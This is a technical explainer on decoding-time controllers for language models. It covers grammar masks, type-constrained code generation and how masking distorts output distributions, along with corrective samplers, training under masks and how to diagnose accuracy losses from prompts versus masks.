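# Training language models to work with decoding-time controllers

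## What a decoding-time controller does to a model's output

A decoding-time controller is a program or a second model that changes what a language model outputs while it generates. Some controllers forbid certain tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds text. Others change the probabilities of tokens, or have the model produce several answers and keep one. Developers use controllers to make output parse as JSON (a standard text format for passing data between programs), to keep generated code free of compile errors, and to pick the best of many attempts at a mathematics problem. The controller is separate from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most developers train a model without the controller it will later run with, and as a result the two together can do worse than the model alone.

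### From scores to tokens

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent responding to a message about a refund, with a vocabulary of four tokens that each start an action. The scores are 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

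The decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which here is `lookup_order`. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in five starts with `escalate_case`. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts how random the draw is. The decoder divides every score by T before it applies softmax. At T = 0.5, the probability of `lookup_order` rises to 0.869. At T = 2, it falls to 0.453, and that of `deny_request` rises from 0.019 to 0.079. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

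The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the loop repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, because a less probable first token can lead to a much more probable continuation. No program can check every continuation, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of twenty tokens. So controllers work on one step at a time, or on a small number of candidates.

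### Four kinds of controller

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, treats most changes to a single decoding step as functions that take in a next-token distribution and return another. Masks, truncation and reweighting fit that description, but selection and search don't because they compare longer stretches of text.

A mask is the list of tokens that a controller permits at one step; all others get probability zero. The list usually comes from a grammar (formal rules for which strings belong to a language) or from a type checker, the part of a compiler that checks that a program uses numbers as numbers and text as text. After the opening brace of a JSON object, for instance, the grammar allows only white space, a quotation mark that starts a field name, or a closing brace, so the mask removes every token that begins with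 anything else. XGrammar and llguidance, two of the masking engines that *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) reviews, keep the overhead of masking low when the grammar is available in advance.

Truncation also removes tokens, but it selects them using the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee valid output. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the support agent chooses between `lookup_order` at 0.76 and `escalate_case` at 0.24. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three tokens and removes only `deny_request`. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed k discards reasonable tokens when the probabilities are spread out and keeps poor ones when they are concentrated. Some providers have withdrawn these settings. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation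 says the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends JSON schemas (descriptions of the fields an output must contain) or a thinking-level setting instead.

Reweighting changes the probabilities of tokens without ruling any out. Suppose a second model estimates, for each candidate token, how likely the customer's case is to end well, and the controller uses those estimates to double the weight of `ask_clarify`. After rescaling, the probability of `ask_clarify` rises from 0.142 to 0.249, and the other three probabilities shrink in proportion. `deny_request` remains possible, at 0.017. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the essential difference from a mask in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, since only a mask rules out a bad continuation, while prompting, further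 training and reweighting can make it rare.

Best-of-N, the simplest form of selection, draws N complete answers and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the scorer always recognises a correct solution, four attempts raise the success rate to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real scorers make mistakes, and a larger N produces more answers that they overrate. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities, but it can greatly change the distribution of final answers. Search applies selection to unfinished text. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, extends each of them, and drops the least probable. Guided search uses a scorer to choose among continuations. This is often a prefix scorer, a learned function that predicts from a partial output how good the finished one will be.

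### Notation and the masking formula

The symbols below mostly follow Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, who train models to work under a grammar mask.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | the prompt |
| $y$ | a whole output |
| $y_t$ and $y_{<t}$ | the token at step $t$, and everything generated before it |
| $\pi_\theta$ | the model alone, with weights $\theta$ |
| $C$ | the controller |
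| $\pi_\theta^C$ | the distribution that model and controller produce together |
| $M_t$ | the mask: the set of tokens that $C$ permits at step $t$ |
| $Z_t$ | the permitted mass: the total probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to the tokens in $M_t$ |

For a mask, the joint distribution at one step is

$$\pi_\theta^C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t} & \text{if } y_t \in M_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in M_t} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

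In the support agent example, if the order record is already open and company policy reserves refusals for human staff, the mask permits only `escalate_case` and `ask_clarify`. The permitted mass is 0.202 + 0.142 = 0.344. Dividing each action's probability by this mass gives `escalate_case` a probability of 0.202 / 0.344 = 0.587 and `ask_clarify` 0.413.

The mask leaves the ratio between the two permitted tokens unchanged, at about 1.4 to 1, so information about which suits the customer better still comes entirely from the model. The rescaling also hides how much the controller changed. Without the mask, about 66% of runs would have taken a forbidden action at this step. If the model had given each permitted token a hundredth of the probability it did, the masked probabilities would still be 0.587 and 0.413. A valid output made of tokens to which the model gave very low probability can therefore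 look probable after rescaling, which is why Tuccio and colleagues compute their training signals from the unmasked probabilities. Recording only the masked probabilities loses this information, so it makes sense to log $Z_t$ as well.

The divisions accumulate over a whole output, so the pair gives a valid output $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by the product of all the $Z_t$ along its path. If the permitted mass is 0.9 at each of ten steps, those steps together multiply the output's probability by about 2.9. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a mask can never lower the probability of a correct answer that it permits, since no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. The proof holds the prompt and any preceding reasoning fixed, and it counts a correct answer in a forbidden format as wrong. Masking still doesn't reproduce the conditional distribution (the model's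 own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled), because the product of the $Z_t$ differs from one output to the next.

Many implementations add minus infinity to the score of each forbidden token before softmax, which has the same effect as the formula. Others draw a token first and run a checker on it. If the checker rejects the token, they set its probability to zero, rescale and draw again. Both methods produce the same distribution, so the choice between them depends on speed.

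The order in which controllers run, however, can matter a great deal. Top-p sampling with p = 0.6 keeps only `lookup_order`. If the support agent's mask runs next, it removes that token and leaves nothing to sample. Running the mask first avoids the problem, as long as the model gives at least one permitted token some probability.

### Sound and complete checkers

The formula assumes that the set $M_t$ is known. For a grammar or a type system, $M_t$ has to be computed by a constraint checker, a controller that decides whether a partial output can be continued into a valid one. An ordinary compiler can't do this without modification, because it is built to check finished programs and reports errors on partial ones that could still become valid.

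A sound checker accepts only valid outputs. A complete checker accepts every valid output. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. A half-written function has converted some text into a number, stored it under the name `num`, and begun a call that reads `parseInt(num`. Here are five ways to go on:

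| Continuation | Syntax checker | Type checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | the program has no variable called `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is a number, so nothing can call it |
| `, 10` | accepts | rejects | `parseInt` needs text as its first argument |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | this turns the number back into text |

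The model CodeLlama 34B, running alone, wrote `, 10`. With the type checker as its controller it wrote `.toString()`, and the program compiled.

Soundness depends on what counts as valid. The syntax checker gets all five right if a valid program only has to parse, but it is unsound if the program has to compile, since it lets through three continuations that lead to compile errors. Mündler and colleagues found that type errors, which no syntax mask would have prevented, made up 94% of compile errors on average across the models they tested.

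The type checker built by Mündler and colleagues is sound but incomplete. To decide whether an expression can still reach the required type, it searches through chains of operations, and it stops at very complicated types so that the search always ends. It also covers only part of TypeScript. The mask therefore blocks some correct programs, and when it does, the user gets a different program and no error message. To limit this problem in their experiments, Mündler and colleagues kept any program that compiled without the mask and used the mask only to regenerate those that failed. Compile errors then fell by more than half when models wrote new functions or translated them from Python.

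A checker can also be incomplete by accident. Model tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar, because one token may contain several symbols or part of one. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) found that SynCode, a widely cited masking tool, masked valid tokens under a grammar for the Go language with all three model vocabularies they tried. They call this a soundness bug, although by the definitions above it is incompleteness. Nguyen and colleagues use "soundness" differently, to mean that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, so anyone comparing tools has to check which meaning is intended.

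Even a sound and complete checker doesn't guarantee a finished or correct program. It doesn't make generation stop, so the output can reach a length limit partway through the program. And a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing.

### Reinforcement learning in one paragraph

A controller changes a model's outputs without changing its weights. Developers often use reinforcement learning to adapt the weights to a controller. The model generates a group of outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt. A reward function gives each rollout a number, such as 1 if the generated code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Each rollout's advantage measures how much better it did than the others. Tuccio and colleagues calculate it as the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the rest of the group. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each failure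 gets −2/3. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If this training goes far enough, the model can produce odd text that happens to earn a high reward, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The aim is to maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the model's rollouts, where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

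### What to leave to the weights

Zhang and colleagues propose that the controller handle whatever a program can enumerate at the moment of generation, and that the model handle the rest. One of their cases is TileLang, a small language for code that runs on graphics processors. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept writing `T.Buffer`, a name from a related dialect, where TileLang requires `T.Tensor`. Masking the wrong name takes the same small amount of computation whether the model gives it a probability of 1% or 99%. But a list of permitted tokens cannot determine which algorithm to use or what a database query is supposed to find.

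When a mask removes a token with a probability of 99%, the choice falls among tokens that share the last 1%, and ordinary training may have done little to put those in a sensible order. How much this matters probably varies. Nguyen and colleagues ran masks on models with no special training and found that, with the same prompt and output format, the masked model matched or beat the unmasked one. Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with the grammar mask switched on during rollouts, and the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained ones under the same mask with greedy decoding. The two findings are compatible, since training can still improve a model's results under a mask that does no harm. Someone with a particular model and controller has to decide which parts of the job to leave to the weights, which to leave to the controller, and whether the model needs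 training for that split.

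## How token masking can produce valid but wrong output

Suppose a model's first token is `x` with probability 0.6, `y` with probability 0.3 and `z` with probability 0.1. (Here `x` and `y` are tokens, not the prompt and the output.) The grammar accepts only two outputs, `x p` and `y q`. After `x`, the model gives `p` a probability of only 0.01, because it nearly always follows `x` with a token the grammar forbids. After `y`, it gives `q` a probability of 0.9.

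At the first step, the mask removes `z`. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, so rescaling raises `x` from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. At the second step, only `p` may follow `x`, so rescaling raises `p` from 0.01 to 1. The model and mask together therefore produce `x p` in 67% of runs. Without the mask, the model gives `x p` a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and `y q` a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is 45 times as high. Conditioning the model's distribution on valid output would preserve that ratio.

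| Output | Model alone | With the mask | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x p` | 0.6% | 66.7% | 2.2% |
| `y q` | 27.0% | 33.3% | 97.8% |
| anything invalid | 72.4% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding makes this worse. It picks `x`, the most probable permitted token, and then has to write `p`, so it produces `x p` every time.

If `y q` is the right answer, the mask raises its probability from 27% to 33%, in line with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. But two runs in three now produce a wrong answer that parses, so a parser can't detect the failure. Without the mask, most bad runs would produce text that doesn't parse, and a program could catch the error and try again.

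### The conditional distribution

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the set of valid outputs. The conditional distribution gives a valid output $y$ the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{L}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{L}} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

and every other output zero. To sample from it one token at a time, a controller has to multiply each token's probability by a second number:

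$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \mathcal{L}) \propto \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot F(y_{\le t}).$$

Here $F(y_{\le t})$ is the probability that the model, running alone from this point, would finish with a valid output. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it future validity in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. In the example, $F$ is 0.01 after `x` and 0.9 after `y`, and the products 0.6 × 0.01 and 0.3 × 0.9 normalize to the correct 2% and 98%.

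A mask treats $F$ as 1 whenever a valid completion exists, however unlikely the model is to write it, and as 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the right probabilities at a step if and only if $F$ is the same for all permitted tokens. If the model had given `p` a probability of 0.9 after `x`, the mask in the example would have given the right probabilities.

Computing $F$ means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. For a simple enough model, a program could save work by treating all prefixes that reach the same point in the grammar alike. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that this fails for a language model because each of its probabilities depends on every earlier token, so two prefixes at the same point in the grammar can give their continuations quite different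 probabilities. Nie and colleagues show that the grammar alone can make $F$ hard to compute. For context-free grammars, the kind that describes most programming languages, computing $F$ exactly is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check), even when the model ignores context.

The distortion can be large with real models. Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts `00000` and any five-digit string starting with 1. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1, because every run that began with 0 had to finish as `00000`. Nie and colleagues measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.64 in the two-token example. For Qwen3-8B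 and sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It reached 0.996 for balanced brackets, an extreme case because the model alone would have written a valid string about once in ten million attempts.

### Learning from earlier samples

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which runs the model without a mask and discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. In the two-token example, this takes 1 / 0.276, or about 3.6 attempts on average. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 500 test scripts for the SQLite database, of which 2 were valid under a strict grammar. At that rate, each valid script takes an average of 250 attempts.

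Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the conditional distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and improves its estimate of $F$ with each sample:

1. Set $F$ to 1 for every token that the mask permits.
2. Generate an output, choosing each token in proportion to its probability times the current estimate of $F$.
3. At each step along that output, note how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens.
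4. Work back from the end of the output to the start, lowering the estimates of $F$ to account for that lost probability, and return to step 2.

If the first sample in the two-token example is `x p`, the estimate for `x` drops to 0.01, and the next run starts with `x` only 2% of the time. If the first sample is `y q`, the estimate for `y` drops to 0.9 while the estimate for `x` stays at 1. The probability of `x` then rises from 67% to 69%, so the correction slightly increases the error. ASAp recovers as soon as it samples `x p`, but a real grammar has a vast number of branches, and ASAp can correct for a branch only after visiting it.

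Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. On some problems, ASAp had barely moved towards the conditional distribution after all 2,000. Its effect on correctness also varied. On one problem, 1,588 of its samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking, while on another 69 were correct, compared with 363. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 14 grammars for bit-vector expressions, where ASAp took 16.6 seconds per answer and masking took 3.0. With a cap of 100 samples per grammar, ASAp came closer than masking to the conditional distribution on only three of the 14.

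*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids the biased early samples. It generates without a mask and rejects invalid outputs, so even its first answer follows the conditional distribution exactly. After each attempt, it uses the grammar to find every forbidden token along the path, including those the model didn't choose, and removes their probability from later attempts. On SQLite scripts and similar tasks, this lowered the rejection rate to 70–95% after 100 samples, or roughly 3 to 20 attempts per valid answer. An older method that rules out only the failures it has seen sometimes still rejected more than 99% after 1,000 samples. The savings depend on generating many outputs from the same prompt, so the method suits software testing much better than a chat assistant that answers each question once.

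Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked output and repeatedly propose a replacement, also generated under the mask. The sampler always accepts a replacement that masking underproduces relative to the current output, and accepts others only occasionally. In the two-token example, it always accepts `y q` as a replacement for `x p`, and accepts the reverse one time in 90. After ten proposals, the output is `x p` about 3% of the time. This takes up to ten extra generations per answer. On the benchmarks of Park and colleagues, ten proposals reduced the KL divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ, zero when they match) about fivefold compared with masking.

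### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo runs several partial outputs, called particles, side by side and moves computation to the more promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, where it uses a similar amount of computation to beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) combined it with a mask. At each step, every particle draws its next token under the mask, and the controller multiplies the particle's weight by $Z_t$, the permitted mass at that step. The controller then redraws the set of particles in proportion to their weights, which copies heavy particles and drops light ones.

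Masking divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by $Z_t$ at each step, and multiplying the weights by $Z_t$ cancels that division. Take 900 particles in the two-token example. About 600 start with `x` and 300 with `y`, all with weight 0.9. At the second step the permitted mass is 0.01 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, so the total weights become 600 × 0.009 = 5.4 and 300 × 0.81 = 243. This gives `x p` the correct share, 5.4 / 248.4, or 2.2%.

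With four particles, the result is much rougher. In about one run in five, all four start with `x`, and reweighting can't recover a `y` that was never sampled. The penalty for `x` also comes one step after the choice. In a long program, it might come hundreds of tokens later, when every surviving particle contains the same mistake.

The weights require $Z_t$, which is easy to get from a grammar mask but slow to compute when the checker is a slow program and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, solve this with a sampler that checks tokens only as it draws them and excludes those that fail. After one draw passes, the sampler continues until a second draw passes. If it rejected $n$ tokens in total, and those rejected before the first pass had a combined probability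 of $\psi$, it estimates the permitted mass $Z_t$ as $(1 - \psi)/(n + 1)$. Individual estimates are noisy, but they average out to the true $Z_t$, which is enough for the weights to be valid.

The table gives their results with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The score is accuracy, except for molecules, where it measures how drug-like the compound is. The method in the middle column samples from the same distribution as a full mask, and the one in the last column uses five particles.

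| Task | Model alone | Masked distribution | With sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (SQL) | 0.53 in 0.79 s | 0.57 in 1.07 s | 0.61 in 5.33 s |
| JSON documents | 0.68 in 2.37 s | 0.78 in 3.78 s | 0.90 in 10.51 s |
| Planning goals | 0.03 in 1.07 s | 0.18 in 0.77 s | 0.53 in 2.62 s |
| Molecules | 0.15 in 0.52 s | 0.57 in 0.58 s | 0.57 in 1.52 s |
| Text patterns | 0.57 in 0.10 s | 0.99 in 0.13 s | 0.99 in 0.36 s |

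The correction took about 2.6 to 5 times as long as masking and improved results on three of the five tasks. It didn't help on molecules and text patterns, where the checker allows a token only if a valid completion exists. On the other three tasks, the checker allows some tokens that have no valid completion, so part of the gain probably comes from dropping outputs that could no longer become valid, rather than from restoring the model's preferences.

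A faster method sometimes does nearly as well as the full correction. On SQL, Lipkin and colleagues also sampled ten answers without masking and discarded the invalid ones. This scored 0.60 and took 2.76 seconds, about half as long as the full correction took. On planning goals, the same method scored only 0.21, because the model rarely wrote a valid goal unaided.

### Looking ahead with a simpler model

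Some controllers estimate $F$ before choosing a token. Ctrl-G (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, 2024) does this with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator that moves through a fixed set of internal states. Each state emits tokens with fixed probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current one.

Ctrl-G first trains the hidden Markov model to imitate samples from the language model. The user then writes the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a sequence of tokens and accepts or rejects it. Before generation starts, Ctrl-G fills in a table, working backwards from the last token. For each position and each pair of states, one from the Markov model and one from the automaton, the table holds the probability that the remaining text will end in acceptance. Prefixes that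 reach the same pair at the same position share an entry, which avoids the exponential sum. During generation, Ctrl-G looks up the estimate of $F$ for each candidate token and multiplies it by the language model's probability for that token. The work for one output is proportional to $nmh^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, $m$ the number of transitions in the automaton and $h$ the number of hidden states.

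Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence that has to end in "in the park". Almost any opening can still lead to that ending, so a mask removes few tokens until the end. Guidance, a masking library, produced disjointed text about a silhouette and something "heavily secured", with the required phrase added at the end. Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

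The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If the hidden Markov model estimated $F$ after `x` as 0.02, double the true value, `x p` would come out 4% of the time instead of 2%. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, correct the remaining error by using such lookahead inside sequential Monte Carlo. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on writing function calls in JSON. With lookahead and four particles, the model chose the right call with the right arguments in 70.5% of cases, compared with 69.7% with an ordinary mask and sixteen particles. On SQL, lookahead did worse than masking when both used one particle (56.2% against 59.8%) and better when both used four (67.9% against 65.4%).

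Generation with an ordinary mask took 1.08 times as long as with the model alone. With lookahead, it took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, which also needed a one-time preparation of two to five GPU-hours. Many developers would not accept this much extra computation for a gain of one or two points. Dang and colleagues tested a faster method that may be more useful. Their mask allowed only tokens from which a valid output could still be completed within the length limit. Generation took 1.10 times as long as with the model alone, and the share of valid JSON calls rose from about 95% to 100%.

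Özgü and colleagues predict validity directly instead of imitating the language model. They train a small logistic regression on 1,000 of the model's outputs to predict whether an output will end up valid, given the parser's current position and the candidate token. On 12 of their 14 grammars, this came closer than masking to the conditional distribution. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking, because it avoided long forced completions. They did not measure whether the answers were correct, and each new grammar requires a new predictor.

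### The model's own preferences can be wrong

All these methods are designed to reproduce the model's own preferences among valid outputs. In the two-token example, masking produces `x p` 67% of the time, and a perfect correction would cut that to 2% even if `x p` were the right answer.

In practice, more probable outputs are not always better. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used outputs from masking and from corrected samplers as starting points for automated testing of SQLite. Outputs from all the corrected samplers reached more of SQLite's code than those from masking, but outputs from the samplers closest to the conditional distribution reached slightly less than those from the other corrected samplers. Tuccio and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for outputs to which its untrained version assigned high probability could make it perform worse than that untrained version, since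 such outputs tend to be generic and lose information from the input.

As with single tokens under a mask, ordinary training may have done little to rank whole outputs that the model would almost never write, such as the valid bracket strings.

Training can change the model's own token probabilities. In the example, it could teach the model to follow `x` with `p`, or to start with `y`, whichever is correct. It also moves the extra computation from every answer to a single training run. On two of three tasks, the model that Tuccio and colleagues trained matched or beat sampling corrections that generated ten times as much text per answer.

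## Finding where the loss comes from: the prompt, the mask or an incomplete checker

Suppose a developer switches on a JSON mask, and accuracy on a set of test questions falls from 62% to 56%. Training the model to work with the mask will help only if the mask caused the loss. The developer probably also changed the prompt to ask for JSON, and that alone can change how the model answers. The checker behind the mask may also reject correct outputs, and then it makes sense to repair the checker first. The developer can distinguish these causes with a few runs of the same questions before paying for training.

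### Three runs of the same questions

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separate the cost of the prompt from the cost of the mask by generating answers under three conditions:

| Run | Prompt | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Free | describes the task | off |
| Requested | describes the task and the format | off |
| Enforced | the same as in the requested run | on |

The drop in accuracy from the free run to the requested run comes from the prompt, and any further drop in the enforced run comes from the mask. Comparing the free run directly with the enforced run gives the sum of the two losses. Lee and colleagues left out the fourth combination, a mask with no mention of the format in the prompt, because it produces incoherent text.

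Since all three runs use the same questions, the developer can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, asking for JSON makes 90 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy then falls by four percentage points. McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues use, is based only on the 140 questions whose answers changed. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely, which here is less than one in a thousand.

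It helps to score each answer twice. A strict score counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format, while a lenient score counts a correct answer in any format. Ray (2026) also recommends tracking the share of outputs that are valid but wrong, in *The Constraint Tax*.

Scoring errors can add to the measured loss. Lee and colleagues first marked mathematics outputs with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the key. The program rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key was "3,5,7", and it made such mistakes more often on formatted outputs than on free-form ones. The average loss on mathematics appeared to be 10.1 points, but it was 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent.

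### What to log in the enforced run

Accuracy shows how much the mask costs, and logs can help show where. Besides the permitted mass $Z_t$ at each step, the developer should record the probability that the unmasked model gave to the chosen token. These yield two figures for an output of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{distortion} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{Z_t} \qquad\qquad \text{average surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

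*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distortion, averaged over masked outputs, equals the KL divergence between the masked distribution and the model's own. The average surprise, usually called the average negative log-likelihood, is high when an output consists of tokens that the model would rarely have picked. In the two-token example, using natural logarithms, the wrong output `x p` has a distortion of 4.7 and an average surprise of 2.6, while `y q` has a distortion of 0.2 and an average surprise of 0.7.

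The figures are mainly useful for choosing which steps to inspect, since a high figure doesn't prove harm. A chat model may put most of the probability for its first token on a word such as "Ok". A mask that requires an opening brace then removes most of the probability at that step, but the rest of the output may still be fine.

The log should also include the length of each output and whether it ended normally or reached a token or time limit. A mask can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the token limit, and average accuracy doesn't show this.

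Two further tests apply to the checker itself. The first runs it on the correct outputs from the requested run. The mask would have blocked any output the checker rejects. The second test compares the requested and enforced runs at temperature zero. If an unmasked output is valid and the checker is complete, the mask permits every token in it. The most probable token at each step therefore stays the most probable, and the output should be the same apart from occasional rounding differences. If many valid outputs change, either the checker is incomplete or something else differs between the two runs.

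### How much of the loss comes from the prompt

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and on four closed models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a reasoning field before the answer field. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

Under lenient scoring, the open models answered an average of 61.5% of questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when a mask enforced it. The mask raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy.

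The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect was present when the prompt only requested the format. In the other three, it appeared only with the mask. The average loss was 3.9 points from a prompt with the grammar and examples, and 1.6 points from the mask. The sampling corrections in the previous section would therefore probably recover little for these models and tasks, because most of the loss occurs without any mask.

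The prompt seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted output was shorter than the free one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were correct in free text were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a great deal, and at the extremes more than 40% of them did. Letting the model reason before it starts the formatted output recovered most of the loss.

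Closed models did better. When the prompt only requested a format, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average than in free text. But GPT-5.4 nano did much worse once a mask enforced formats other than JSON, and the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points even when the format was only requested. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models do better because of training on structured output, other training or size. They also warn against applying their results to code or tool calls, where a constraint affects the content of an answer as well as its presentation.

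### Why some experiments blame the mask

Reddy and colleagues ran the same three-way comparison on the same mathematics problems and found the opposite split. The table shows accuracy for three of their six models.

| Model | Free | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

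Across all six, the prompt cost between 0.2 and 5.2 points, and the mask cost a further 9 to 28.

The schema probably explains much of the difference. One of their examples asks "If 3(2x−1) = 81, what is x?" and requires a JSON object with a single field for the final answer. Without the mask, a model can work through the problem before it writes the object, even if the prompt describes the schema, but the mask forces it to answer straight after the field name. The masked model answered 27, the result of the first step (2x − 1 = 27), instead of 14. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low permitted mass, but a mask that leaves no room for working would lower accuracy even if the model gave every brace and quotation mark a high probability.

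Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask can't make a permitted correct answer less likely, but their proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover this case. In their experiments, the required JSON included a field for reasoning, or the model reasoned in free text first. They distinguish masks that enforce only a format from masks that also rule out impossible answers. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B, reasoning in free text and then giving its answer in JSON, scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a mask for the format alone. It scored 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With the stricter mask, it wrote "aady".

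A third type of mask constrains the reasoning itself, and its results were less consistent. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on two mathematics benchmarks, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on one of them.

Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt causes most of the gap between free text and JSON. Lee and colleagues find that the mask then lowers scores slightly, while Nguyen and colleagues find that it raises them. Much of this difference comes from scoring, because only Lee and colleagues give credit for a correct answer in a broken format. Under the stricter score, Gemma 2 9B solved 0% of a set of school mathematics problems in unmasked JSON and 86.7% with the mask, because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed. Outputs often failed to parse because models wrapped their JSON in a Markdown code fence, which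 many programs can strip. A developer whose program strips fences should accept fenced answers in both the scoring and the grammar, since otherwise the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the mask.

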